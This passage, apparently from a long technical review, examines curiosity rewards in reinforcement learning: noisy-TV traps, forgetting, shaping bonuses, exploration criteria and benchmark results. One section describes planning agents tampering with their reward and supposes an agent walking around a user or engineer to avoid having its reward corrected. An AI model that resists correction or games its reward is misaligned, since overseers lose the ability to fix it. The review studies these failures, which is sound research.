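Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour policies that pursue reward. Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. He argued that if reward and task completion go together early in training, an agent might come to pursue either or both, and might then avoid experiences that would change its goal.

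Lukas Finnveden found this plausible only if the two are almost perfectly correlated. If they regularly differ a little, an agent that reasons about reward has a steady advantage. This objection is especially strong for curious agents, because prediction error and learning differ wherever there is noise.

A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, challenges the argument even for model-free training. It describes how such training, which involves no planning, can produce a policy that tracks reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and if the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can learn during training that the levers sometimes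 swap. After a handful of failures, it switches to the right lever even though its weights are frozen.

### How to tell a habit from a plan

If a stuck agent is only following a habit, it should fall into traps it stumbles on and ignore distant ones that have never rewarded it. Burda and colleagues' agents fit the first half of this prediction, since they had the remote control from the start. Aslanides's agent, however, planned ahead, so it went straight to the reward-changing tile once the tile was within its planning range.

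The lever test could be adapted to curiosity. Researchers would train an agent in a building with a noisy TV, then freeze its policy, replace the static with a still picture and start an unfamiliar source of noise in another room. An agent acting from habit would keep pressing the remote, while one pursuing prediction error would soon leave the screen and look for noise elsewhere. The second behaviour would count against the gaming view, or at least against the idea that the trapped agent doesn't represent its reward. Walking towards a new screen would be only weak evidence that the agent pursues prediction error, because a habit learned in front of one screen may generalise to others.

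If the habit view is right, the agent should also leave once the designer corrects the reward and continues training. Most policy-gradient algorithms subtract the expected reward from the reward received, so if a press that used to bring 0.3 points now brings 0, further pressing becomes less likely. The agent might still leave slowly, because it has collected little recent data about anywhere else. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained separate agents with each reward instead of correcting the reward of an agent already stuck, so their results don't test this prediction.

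If a curious agent resisted the correction, that would be much stronger evidence of planning. In the rocks-and-diamonds world of Everitt and colleagues (2021), one kind of planning agent walks around the user who would correct its reward function, so that it can keep collecting rocks. If a curious agent avoided an engineer who was about to repair its reward, its behaviour would be hard to explain as habit.

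### When the reward function is the learner

The best reply for defenders of the wireheading view comes from Leike and colleagues' own account of tampering, which includes the feedback that trains the reward model among the parts of the reward process an agent might interfere with. A curious agent influences the equivalent of that feedback whenever it chooses where to look, because its observations train the world model inside its reward function. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, whether an agent is tampering also depends on a prior decision about which part of the environment counts as the reward function.

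The usual boundary fits curious agents badly, as one defence suggested by Amodei and colleagues shows. To stop an agent from influencing its reward function, the designer could train the function in advance and then fix it. But curiosity works only if the reward function changes, because a curious agent with a fixed world model would get 1 point on every visit to the first unfamiliar room and would never have a reason to leave.

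The gaming view can still explain the television. If the designer stopped training the world model after two visits to the room, the television would still give more reward than the room, so static can trap an agent that can no longer influence its reward function.

Some other traps do depend on that influence, such as forgetting a room and relearning it to earn reward for one-step learning progress. This resembles the cleaning robot dumping out dirt and collecting it again, which is plainly gaming because the robot changes the floor and leaves the dirt counter alone. The curious agent changes the model that computes its reward, so its version of the trick is both gaming and tampering.

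## Does the agent act on its own future learning?

An agent can deliberately manipulate its own learning only if it considers what it will learn when it chooses actions. Under the gaming view, a curiosity trap doesn't require this foresight, because the television only has to offer more reward than the room currently does. The two views therefore lead to different predictions about an agent that can foresee changes in its own world model.

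Most trained agents don't foresee their own future learning. *BAMDP Shaping* models standard algorithms, including policy gradients and Q-learning, as following whichever policy looks best under their current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. Its example is a caterpillar on a weed that gives 21 points per meal. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 points per meal and otherwise gives nothing. Each move between the plants loses 5 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420 points and moving to the bush for good is worth 280, so the standard algorithm stays. Trying the bush and coming back if it is empty would be worth about 600. The algorithm misses this plan because its calculation leaves out the possibility of changing policy after seeing what the bush gives.

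The usual training loop also hides the effects of learning from the agent. Burda and colleagues trained in batches, so what the world model learned from an action could affect the reward only in a later batch. Algorithms like theirs estimate rewards beyond the current batch from the agent's observations, which don't include the state of the world model. An action that made the model forget something would therefore get little credit for the rewards that followed.

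### Bonuses that the agent has already spent

A curiosity reward is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives the example of a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. A policy whose input doesn't show whether the step is odd or even can't choose well on both. A curious agent has the same problem when its observations don't show how often it has visited a room.

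Value estimates lag behind the shrinking reward. Suppose an agent expects 1 point from a room, the reward drops to zero, and the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual reward after each visit. The estimate takes 7 visits to fall below 0.5 and 22 to fall below 0.1. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) points out that agents with such estimates explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

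They propose learning two separate values, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choosing actions by Q + κU. The designer can change κ during training, or set it to zero to stop exploration immediately. Learning the values separately keeps outdated exploration bonuses out of Q, but U still has to track a changing reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that train a separate exploration policy.

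An agent can also abandon a place it has only partly explored. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls this detachment. In its example, the agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores part of one, uses up the novelty bonuses near the entrance, and switches to the other maze, where bonuses are still close by. After the agent finishes that maze, unexplored rooms remain in the first, but the path to them no longer gives reward.

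With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 point thirty steps away is still worth 0.74, so an agent that remembered it would go back even along a path without reward. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) therefore attributes detachment to distance combined with forgetting, because a network has trouble keeping an accurate value for a place that the agent no longer visits. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the agent then has to relearn the route from scratch. If it needed the bonuses to find the route the first time, it will fail to find it again.

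Go-Explore stores the states it has reached and ways to reach them. It returns to a stored state without exploring on the way, then explores from there. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an older alternative, Sutton's Dyna-Q+ of 1990, whose bonus for a state grows with the time since the agent last visited it. This bonus brings the agent back to abandoned places, but it also rewards returning to places where the agent has nothing left to learn.

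### What an agent with foresight would prefer

Suppose instead that an agent could predict every update to its world model and planned accordingly. Its reward is prediction error and its discount factor is 0.99. The room of unfamiliar objects is worth about 2 points if the model learns. If the model doesn't learn, every visit keeps giving 1 point, so the room is worth 100. The television is worth 30. The agent would do best to stay in the room and stop its model from learning there. If it couldn't stop the learning, it would choose the television.

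This agent would also benefit from forgetting. Suppose learning either of two rooms makes the network forget the other. Two visits to a fresh room give 1.5 points, so an agent that switched rooms every two visits would earn 0.75 points per visit, ignoring travel, which is two and a half times what the television gives.

A novelty bonus that uses exact visit counts gives no such incentive, because an agent can't reduce the counts. But the total bonus has no limit. If the Nth visit earns 1/√N, a single place gives about 19 points over 100 visits and 199 over 10,000. Viteri and colleagues show that every policy for the alarm machine earns an infinite total bonus and a long-run average of zero, so neither measure gives the agent a reason to choose one mode over the other.

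Learning progress gives an agent with foresight a reason to learn, if the designer measures it properly. Let eₜ be the world model's error at time t on a fixed set of test transitions. If the reward is the drop in this error, and is negative when the error rises, the rewards add up to

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e_T₋₁ − e_T) = e₀ − e_T

As in Curiosity-Critic, the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last errors. The penalty for forgetting equals the reward for relearning, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. With discounting, it loses reward overall, because the penalty comes first.

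The result changes if the designer sets negative rewards to zero or rewards the absolute value of the change. In the following example, the model's error falls from 1 to 0.25 when it learns a room and returns to 1 when it forgets the room.

| Total reward after | Learning | Forgetting | Relearning | Forgetting again | Relearning again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
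| Negative progress set to zero | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Absolute change in error | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 |

In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020) warn about absolute values because a designer probably doesn't want to reward predictions for getting worse.

Signed progress also fails if the test covers only the room the agent is in. With the two rooms that displace each other in memory, the agent earns 0.75 for relearning the first, while the test misses the rise in its error in the second from 0.25 to 1. The agent then earns another 0.75 for relearning the second room. If the test always covered both rooms, the gain and the loss would cancel. But with a fixed test set, the agent earns nothing for learning about anything outside the set.

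These cycles follow from the reward formulas. No published experiment seems to show a trained agent forgetting on purpose to earn more reward.

### Forgetting that makes old places look new

Trained networks do forget in ways that raise curiosity rewards. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied random network distillation in the Atari game *Jamesbond*, where every episode starts with the same image. The reward for that image kept rising during training, although it should have faded with repetition.

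To find out why, they trained the same kind of predictor on random walks through a 10-by-10 grid. The agent started in the centre of the grid and could not return there until the next episode. The reward for the starting cell fell when every episode lasted 200 steps. It rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the last, because the predictor trained on more and more data from other cells between visits to the start. Agents in *Jamesbond* also survive for longer as they improve.

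The agent in the grid moved at random, so it couldn't have been forgetting on purpose. The experiment shows that forgetting can restore a reward without any foresight by the agent. A trained policy could then return to familiar places just because they had become rewarding again.

Hwang and colleagues also tested how much forgetting an agent can tolerate. Agents had to cross six rooms with the help of a bonus based on visit counts. To simulate forgetting, the researchers multiplied every count by a fixed factor at each iteration. Without this decay, the average task reward reached 0.6 within 10 million steps. With a factor of 0.999, which halves the count of an unvisited state in about 700 iterations, the reward stayed close to zero.

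Their repair, FARCuriosity, uses several predictors. When the prediction error exceeds ten times its recent average, the agent stores the current predictor and starts a new one. It retrieves the old predictor when it sees an observation very similar to the one stored with it. With this method, the reward for the first image of *Jamesbond* stayed almost level after a short initial rise. The scores below are averages of three runs.

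| Game | No curiosity | Random network distillation | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jamesbond* | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
| *River Raid* | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| *Wizard of Wor* | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 210 | 0 |

FARCuriosity did better than random network distillation in eight of sixteen games, mostly ones with very varied scenes. Hwang and colleagues suspect it did worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* because the agent saw few rooms and the method divided similar scenes between predictors.

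### Who controls the learning rate

The same reward can lead an agent towards noise or away from it, depending on how its predictors learn. Linke and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose one of four hidden numbers to observe at each step. One number was constant, one drifted slowly, and two gave noisy readings around a fixed average. A separate predictor tracked each number. An ideal agent would soon learn the constant and the averages of the noisy numbers, then spend most of its time on the drifting one.

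One of their rewards was the change in the predictor's estimate:

reward = α × |observed value − estimate|

where α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the predictor corrects at each step. Like one-step progress, this reward keeps paying for noise unless the updates shrink.

Linke and colleagues compared fixed learning rates with Autostep, a method that lowers α when a predictor's errors keep changing sign and keeps it high when they mostly have the same sign. With fixed rates, the noisy numbers distracted the agent. With Autostep, the same reward led it to concentrate on the drifting number. This gave the lowest overall error of any reward tested, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for squared prediction error. Both figures are averages over 200 runs, using the best settings for each reward.

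A progress reward based on the absolute change in average error behaved in the opposite way. With fixed learning rates, it worked only when the designer chose a particular pair of time windows and made the predictors learn slowly, which increased their error. With Autostep, no setting worked. An agent's behaviour can therefore look best when its predictors are learning less well.

Linke and colleagues recommend that the predictors adjust their own learning rates and the agent only choose what data they get. This also removes a possible incentive to tamper. If the agent could set the learning rates, it could increase its reward in front of noise by raising them so that its predictors followed every random reading. But the agent still has some influence on the learning rates through its choice of data, because Autostep sets them from the errors that those data produce.

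### Letting the agent see its learning state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues remove the non-stationarity by giving the policy the quantities that determine the reward. These are the visit counts for a novelty bonus, and the mean and variance of the visited states for a reward based on their spread. Once these quantities are part of the state, the reward is a fixed function of the state. They call the method SOFE (stationary objectives for exploration) and report that it improved several kinds of exploration bonus, including in three-dimensional mazes and tasks with image observations.

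Including the counts makes the state larger, since the policy has to learn what to do for every combination of location and counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect a larger state to be easier for neural networks to handle than a changing reward. Rewards that come from a trained network are harder to handle, because the changing quantities are the network's weights, and there may be millions of them.

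SOFE also gives the agent information that it could use to plan around its own learning. This seems harmless with exact visit counts, which only go up. With prediction error, it would let the agent recognise that a room gives more reward when the agent's world model has forgotten that room. Making the reward stationary helps the agent optimise it, whether or not the reward is a good one.

### Bonuses that cancel out

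*BAMDP Shaping* goes further and includes the agent's whole history in the state. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent starts out unsure which environment it is in. A policy for a BAMDP is itself a learning algorithm, since it determines what to do after every possible series of observations. The best policy takes the agent's future learning into account, so the caterpillar that follows it tries the bush.

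The paper then asks which bonuses leave this best policy unchanged. Its answer extends a result of 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell on potential-based shaping. The designer gives every history h a number φ(h), its potential, and at each step pays

bonus = γφ(history after the step) − φ(history before the step)

The discounted bonuses add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

as long as the potential stays within limits. The agent can't affect φ₀, the potential at the start, so the bonuses change the value of every policy by the same amount. The paper also proves the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

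An experiment tested this on agents that another program had trained to learn well. Each agent had ten pulls in total on two levers, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and didn't know which was which. The training program adjusted the agent's network to earn more over all ten pulls. The designers added a bonus based on how often the agent had pulled the first lever to pay out. When they used this count as a potential, the program found the best strategy sooner than without a bonus. When they paid the count directly, the program settled on agents that stuck with the first winning lever even when it was the worse one. This shows that optimising a whole course of learning can produce a learner that exploits a bad bonus, although the bonus here wasn't a curiosity reward.

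Ordinary algorithms look for a good policy within an episode, so for them the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. Since it can't keep rising forever, the bonuses eventually become too small to make a much worse policy look better. In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without the bonus, then settled on the right one. An agent rewarded for varying its choices kept returning to the useless levers.

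To deal with the noisy TV, *BAMDP Shaping* divides curiosity into two parts. The potential for learning is the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching static can't keep improving this best accuracy. The agent loses no reward for forgetting, but it earns none for relearning until the model beats its previous best, so repeating the cycle in the table brings no further reward.

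The other part rewards unfamiliar states, using a fixed model's error as the potential. If the potential is 0.3 at the television and 0.1 in the corridor, then without discounting the agent receives a reward of 0.2 when it moves from the corridor to the television, 0 while it stays and −0.2 when it goes back. With a discount factor of 0.99, it receives −0.003 for each step it stays at the television.

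The paper tested this in a row of eight states with a task reward at the far end and a television near the start. Over 20 runs, an agent with a large enough prediction-error bonus reliably ended up at the television. An agent with the two potentials reached the task reward sooner than one with no bonus and didn't get trapped. The faster exploration is less impressive than the escape from the trap, because the designers wrote the fixed model by hand, with larger errors in the half of the row containing the task reward.

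In practice, the designer would have to renew the fixed model and the test transitions periodically, or exploration would stall. The paper suggests replacing the transitions with those that the world model currently predicts worst. Rooms that the model had forgotten could then return to the test. If the accuracy record also restarted at each renewal, an agent that planned across renewals could earn reward for relearning those rooms. The paper requires the test set to stay fixed long enough for the potential to settle, which is sufficient for an agent that plans one episode at a time.

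Because of this cancellation, an agent that planned perfectly through its own learning would get the same total from every policy if there were no task reward, so the bonus would give it no reason to explore. The bonuses help ordinary algorithms because they underestimate the value of information. The caterpillar that foresees its own learning already accounts for that value, so it tries the bush without a bonus.

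## Is any learning reward free of traps?

The bonuses in *BAMDP Shaping* give a perfect planner no reason to explore. Viteri and colleagues, who devised the alarm machine, ask which rewards would make such a planner explore without passing up something it could have learned. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. They report that AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, contributed throughout, from the framing and proofs to the experiments. AI also wrote versions of the proofs that a computer can verify. Such a check can confirm that a result follows from its assumptions, but not that a formula matches the reward another paper proposed.

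The results concern perfect optimisers. Viteri and colleagues work out which policies earn the most of each reward and what evidence those policies collect, without training any networks. A trained agent might never find the best policy, and it might collect evidence during training that its final policy would not.

### Records that can stand in for others

They compare policies by the records of actions and observations that the policies produce. One policy explores better than another if its record could substitute for the other's, but not vice versa.

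Suppose the agent could be in any of several possible worlds and doesn't know which. A decoder is a procedure that takes the record of policy A and uses it to imitate the record that policy B would have produced from the same starting point. It may use random numbers, but it has no information about which world is real beyond A's record. Its error in each world is the distance between the probabilities of the imitated records and those of the genuine ones, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. A's record can stand in for B's if running A for longer can make the best decoder's error in its worst world as small as desired.

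Noise doesn't count under this criterion, because a decoder with a model of static can generate its own. If someone uses the record to choose between options with payoffs from 0 to 1, replacing a genuine record with an imitation lowers their expected payoff by at most the error.

### Which rewards choose the display

The agent with the alarm machine makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Play keeps the display on and shows the agent a random symbol at startup. In both modes, display steps alternate with alarm steps, at which the agent sees whether the alarm rings.

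Inspection explores better. A decoder with an inspecting agent's record has the answer and the alarm's history, and it can compute the display's output from the known rule. Decoding in the other direction fails because a record with no alarm so far, however long, is consistent with the alarm sounding later or never sounding. A decoder that has to reproduce the answer from such a record can therefore do no better than a coin toss, with an error of 1/2.

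Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to no alarm, 1/4 to a ring at the first alarm step, 1/8 to a ring at the second, and so on. Its expected surprise is as follows.

| Step | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| First display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| First alarm step | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |

At startup, inspecting gives 2 bits of surprise, 1 from the answer and 1 from a random colour. Play mode also gives 2 bits, from its random symbol. An agent that skipped inspection then finds the alarm harder to predict, so it gets more reward from the alarm. Playing gives at least as much reward as inspecting at every step, so inspecting is not the better choice for any discount factor between 0 and 1. This result holds for both surprise rewards that Aslanides tested.

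With a novelty bonus of 1/√N, the answer depends on how long the agent collects reward. An agent that inspects then sees at most two observations that aren't blank, so its bonuses shrink quickly. Over 10,000 steps it can earn at most 202 points, while an agent that plays can earn at least 278. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection if the agent counts its reward over any fixed number of steps that is 64 or more.

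Empowerment is 1 bit at every display step in play mode and zero after inspection, so play is best for the long-run average and for every discount factor between 0 and 1. An undiscounted total is less useful because it is infinite for any policy with some chance of playing, so a policy that inspects 99% of the time ties with one that never inspects.

Rewards for variety have similar problems. Viteri and colleagues tested three of them, each in a small environment where one action reveals an unknown bit. The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and varied consequences. Its best policy reveals the bit only a third of the time, because in any one world revealing the bit has one possible outcome and the alternative has two, and this mix makes all three equally likely. An agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over the states never reveals the bit. When an agent learns two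 skills with the skill-discovery reward from *Diversity Is All You Need*, the best policies reveal the bit at most half the time, because a classifier couldn't tell the skills apart if both revealed it.

### Information gain and the horizon

An agent that maximises information gain gets no reward from the random colours, but it may still be indifferent to inspection. It starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit at once, and watching the alarm gradually removes the other. In play mode, watching the alarm eventually removes both bits, so the total gain is the same.

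| Discount factor | Information gain with inspection | Information gain with play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.68 bits | 1.27 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.96 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 1 (no discounting) | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With discounting, the agent inspects because inspecting lets it learn sooner. It also inspects if it counts its gains over any fixed number of steps. If there is no discounting and the task never ends, all policies earn 2 bits. *BAMDP Shaping* explains why timing doesn't matter in that case. Undiscounted information gain is the change in a potential, the agent's certainty, so the total depends only on how certain the agent is at the start and at the end.

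Whether the tie counts as a failure depends on whether the designer needs reliable evidence in every possible world or only in the likely ones. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that skipped inspection puts the probability of a later ring at only about 0.1%, and that figure keeps falling. If the alarm is set for the thousandth step, the agent will be almost certain of the wrong answer until then. The criterion concerns the worst possible world, whereas information gain is an average weighted by the agent's initial beliefs. Viteri and colleagues prove that if errors are averaged in the same way and the total information gain is finite, a policy that explores strictly better always earns more.

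### Four bits at once or three in turn

Other rewards for changes in belief can make an agent prefer to learn less. For example, suppose the environment has four unknown bits, so that 16 possible worlds are equally likely at first. The agent can either see all four bits at once or see three of them, one per step, after which it can never see the fourth.

One reward is the squared Hellinger distance between the old beliefs q and the new beliefs p:

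r = sum over all worlds of (√p − √q)²

If the agent sees all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, which contributes (1 − 1/4)² = 9/16 to the reward. The probability of each of the other 15 worlds falls from 1/16 to 0, which contributes 1/16, so the total is 1.5. Seeing a single bit doubles the probability of half the remaining worlds and eliminates the rest, which earns 2 − √2, or about 0.586, however many worlds remain. Three bits seen one at a time earn about 1.76, so the agent gets more reward by seeing only those three than by seeing all four at once.

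| Reward, without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier reward (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

If the agent learned all four bits one at a time, its total Hellinger reward would be about 2.34, which is more than it would get for learning them all at once. Information gain would be 4 bits either way. Viteri and colleagues show that agents maximising the Hellinger or absolute reward also choose three bits for any discount factor of at least 0.9.

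Neither of these rewards is given for noise, and an agent that maximises either one inspects the alarm machine even without discounting. They avoid the tie that arises with information gain, but they give the agent an incentive to prolong learning. In these examples, changing the reward replaces one bad incentive with another.

The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from Orseau and colleagues, whose information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The four-bit example doesn't contradict that result, because the result covers only what the agent could still do from its current position, and an agent that chose three bits can no longer see the fourth.

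### Two buttons and a compressor

Compression progress has a different weakness. Suppose one button reveals an unknown bit about the environment, and another shows the result of a coin toss. Once the agent presses either button, the display repeats that result forever.

Both buttons produce a random bit followed by copies of it. A compressor with no built-in information about which button is which must therefore give any policy the same expected reward whichever way the buttons are wired. If an optimal policy starts with the left button, it is still optimal when only the right button reveals anything. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such compressor, one of the two wirings has an optimal policy that learns nothing about the environment. The pseudorandom sequences that Looks discusses fool only an agent with limited computing power, but this result holds even if the compressor always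 finds the shortest description.

The proof doesn't show that every optimal policy fails, and it doesn't cover a compressor that is given the wiring. Information gain does better here (1 bit against 0) because its calculation starts from a list of possible worlds that shows which button depends on the world. Without that list, the two records look alike.

### When information gain is enough

If the number of possible worlds is finite, information gain doesn't have the problem it had with the alarm. Viteri and colleagues also assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations and initially gives every possible world a nonzero probability. Under these assumptions, they prove that a policy that explores strictly better always earns a larger undiscounted total reward, whether the reward is information gain or the Brier reward. If some policy can reproduce the records of all the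 others, only policies that can do this earn the maximum.

The proof works because the probability of each possible world is above some fixed minimum. If the least likely world has a probability of 1% and the average error is 0.01%, the error in any one world is at most 1%. The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so the average error can be small even when the error in some worlds is large.

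An infinite set of worlds doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose the agent also gave some probability to a faulty machine that has an alarm set but never rings. The agent could then never learn from silence whether the machine was faulty or had no alarm set, but it could find out by inspecting the machine. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore prefer inspection even without discounting.

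The theorem does not extend to discounted rewards. Suppose an agent must make a permanent choice between learning three bits now and all four after a delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes the three bits if the delay is 29 steps or more, because 4 × 0.99²⁹ is about 2.99. Discounting, which leads the agent to inspect the alarm machine, here leads it to learn less. The theorem also assumes exact beliefs over a known set of worlds, so it doesn't cover practical rewards such as the one Hou and colleagues propose, which only approximate information gain.

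Some environments don't allow complete exploration. If an agent can read either of two unknown bits but never both, no reward can make it learn both. Exploration can also be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, but it may then never learn what those actions would have revealed.

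### A score that works but can't always be computed

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of possible worlds. They list enough finite experiments to approximate anything an agent could do from the start. For each experiment, they calculate the error that remains when a decoder imitates its record from the policy's own, however long the policy runs. The score is

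1 − weighted sum of these errors

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. A policy that maximises this score inspects the alarm machine and chooses all four bits. The designer still has to choose the weights, which matter when the agent can't learn everything.

No general procedure can calculate the score for every policy. Suppose an agent can wait or press a button that reveals an unknown bit. Its policy is to run some computer program one step per turn and wait, pressing the button only if the program stops. The criterion has no deadline, so if the program ever stops, this policy scores as well as pressing the button immediately. Otherwise, it scores the same as waiting forever. A procedure that could calculate the score accurately for every policy could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

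The same argument applies to total undiscounted information gain, which is 1 bit if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. The designer can avoid the problem by counting only a fixed number of steps, but the score can then leave out anything the agent would learn later.

Viteri and colleagues tested short versions of their score on 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds, in which the agent had two actions and two possible observations. They planned three steps ahead using exact descriptions of the worlds, with no training, and then measured each policy's largest error over all 32,768 four-step plans. One version, which minimised the average error in imitating all 128 possible three-step plans, did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in 2 and did worse in 2.

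The test favours the new score because it measures the kind of error the score minimises. Viteri and colleagues also designed the comparison after looking at these cases. They then tried policies that minimised the largest three-step error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the policies from the averaging version. These did better than the averaging policies in 15 sets, tied in 1 and did worse in 6. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's record could exactly replace the other's, so most of these wins reflect different trade-offs about what to learn.

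An earlier benchmark measured how accurately someone could answer yes-or-no questions about the world from the evidence each policy collected. A similar score, based on sixteen experiments, tied with the Brier reward in five of ten sets and lost to it in the other five, so it failed the standard that Viteri and colleagues had set in advance.

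## How much the traps cost trained agents in games and control

An agent that optimises its reward perfectly will use any trap the reward allows, but a trained agent gets stuck only in traps it comes across. Researchers added most of the noisy televisions described so far to their test environments. Similar traps may be rare in ordinary environments, or they may be common but missing from the usual benchmarks.

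### Twenty-four rewards and no television

The broadest recent evidence comes from Keller and colleagues, who tested 24 intrinsic rewards (nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competency) in the same agent, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a world model from its experience and trains its policies on sequences that the model generates. An intrinsic reward can improve the model only by leading the agent to more useful experience.

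The environments were the 25 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, walk or run; Craftax Classic, a survival game about gathering materials and crafting tools; and RoboKitchen, where a simulated robot arm handles kitchen equipment. The agents explored for 5 million steps in Craftax and 1 million elsewhere. Keller and colleagues then used three methods to measure how useful the world models were.

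- In the zero-shot test, the agent learns a task inside its world model, without practising it in the environment. Its score is a percentage of what an agent trained on the task from the start achieves.
- In the transfer test, the agent explores with a two-legged walker, and the resulting world model has to support standing, walking and running. The comparison is with an agent that gathered its experience while learning to stand.
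- In the few-shot test, the agent keeps its world model and stored experience but starts with a fresh task policy. It practises the task for 200,000 steps with the walker, or 500,000 in Craftax, and the comparison is with an agent that starts from nothing.

In the control tasks, where the agents received joint positions instead of images, agents trained on many of the rewards matched the task-trained agent. In Craftax, where the agents received images, the best method reached 51%. Plain prediction error did very well there, while many entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration. The competency rewards, which include empowerment, also fell far behind when the agent had to control the walker from images.

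The best few-shot result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by the longer-lasting novelty that random network distillation measures. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the Never Give Up agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it took more steps in total for a single task. If exploring first saved as many steps on a second task, the totals would be about even, at 6 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without.

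Keller and colleagues did not add noise to any of these environments or discuss noisy TVs. The control tasks use a physics simulator that normally gives the same result for the same action in the same state. Creatures in Craftax move partly at random, but nothing in the game resembles a screen of static. The results therefore show that prediction error works well where there is little noise, but not how well it would work where there is more.

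The rewards also rank as one would expect if noise hardly mattered. The table gives the average gain over starting from scratch in the few-shot tests, as a percentage of the task-trained score.

| Reward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Proto-RL, a novelty reward | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8% |
| Prediction error | 17.7% |
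| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 12.8% |
| CIG, an elaborate estimate of information gain | 10.7% |

Disagreement led prediction error by only about 2 percentage points, although it should resist noise much better. Inverse-dynamics features, which filter out things the agent can't affect, did worse than plain prediction error. Keller and colleagues warn that the methods also differ in their features and settings, so small gaps mean little.

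The design may also have protected the agents. The exploration policy learned from rewards that the agent calculated on sequences generated by its world model, so a television could have trapped it only if the model had learned to generate unpredictable pictures. Nobody has tested this agent with a television in these environments.

### What the agents end up doing

An agent can score well while behaving oddly, and an intrinsic reward can distort behaviour even when the environment has no noise. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) therefore compared where agents spend their time with and without intrinsic rewards. They used five grid-world maps from MiniGrid, mostly ones that an agent can learn without intrinsic rewards, so that they had ordinary behaviour to compare with.

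The experiments tested three bonuses: a novelty reward based on visit counts, a reward for choosing varied actions, and prediction error with inverse-dynamics features. Each was tested with and without Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which adjusts a bonus so that in theory it can't change which policy is best. Ten agents were trained for each combination of map and reward.

Their measure, policy divergence, adds up the differences between two agents' shares of time on each tile. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the agents never use the same tile. At 0.8, one agent would have to move 40% of its time to other tiles to match the other agent. The table compares the fully trained agents with agents that had no bonus. It omits a second, larger DoorKey map, which most agents failed to learn.

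| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Varied actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
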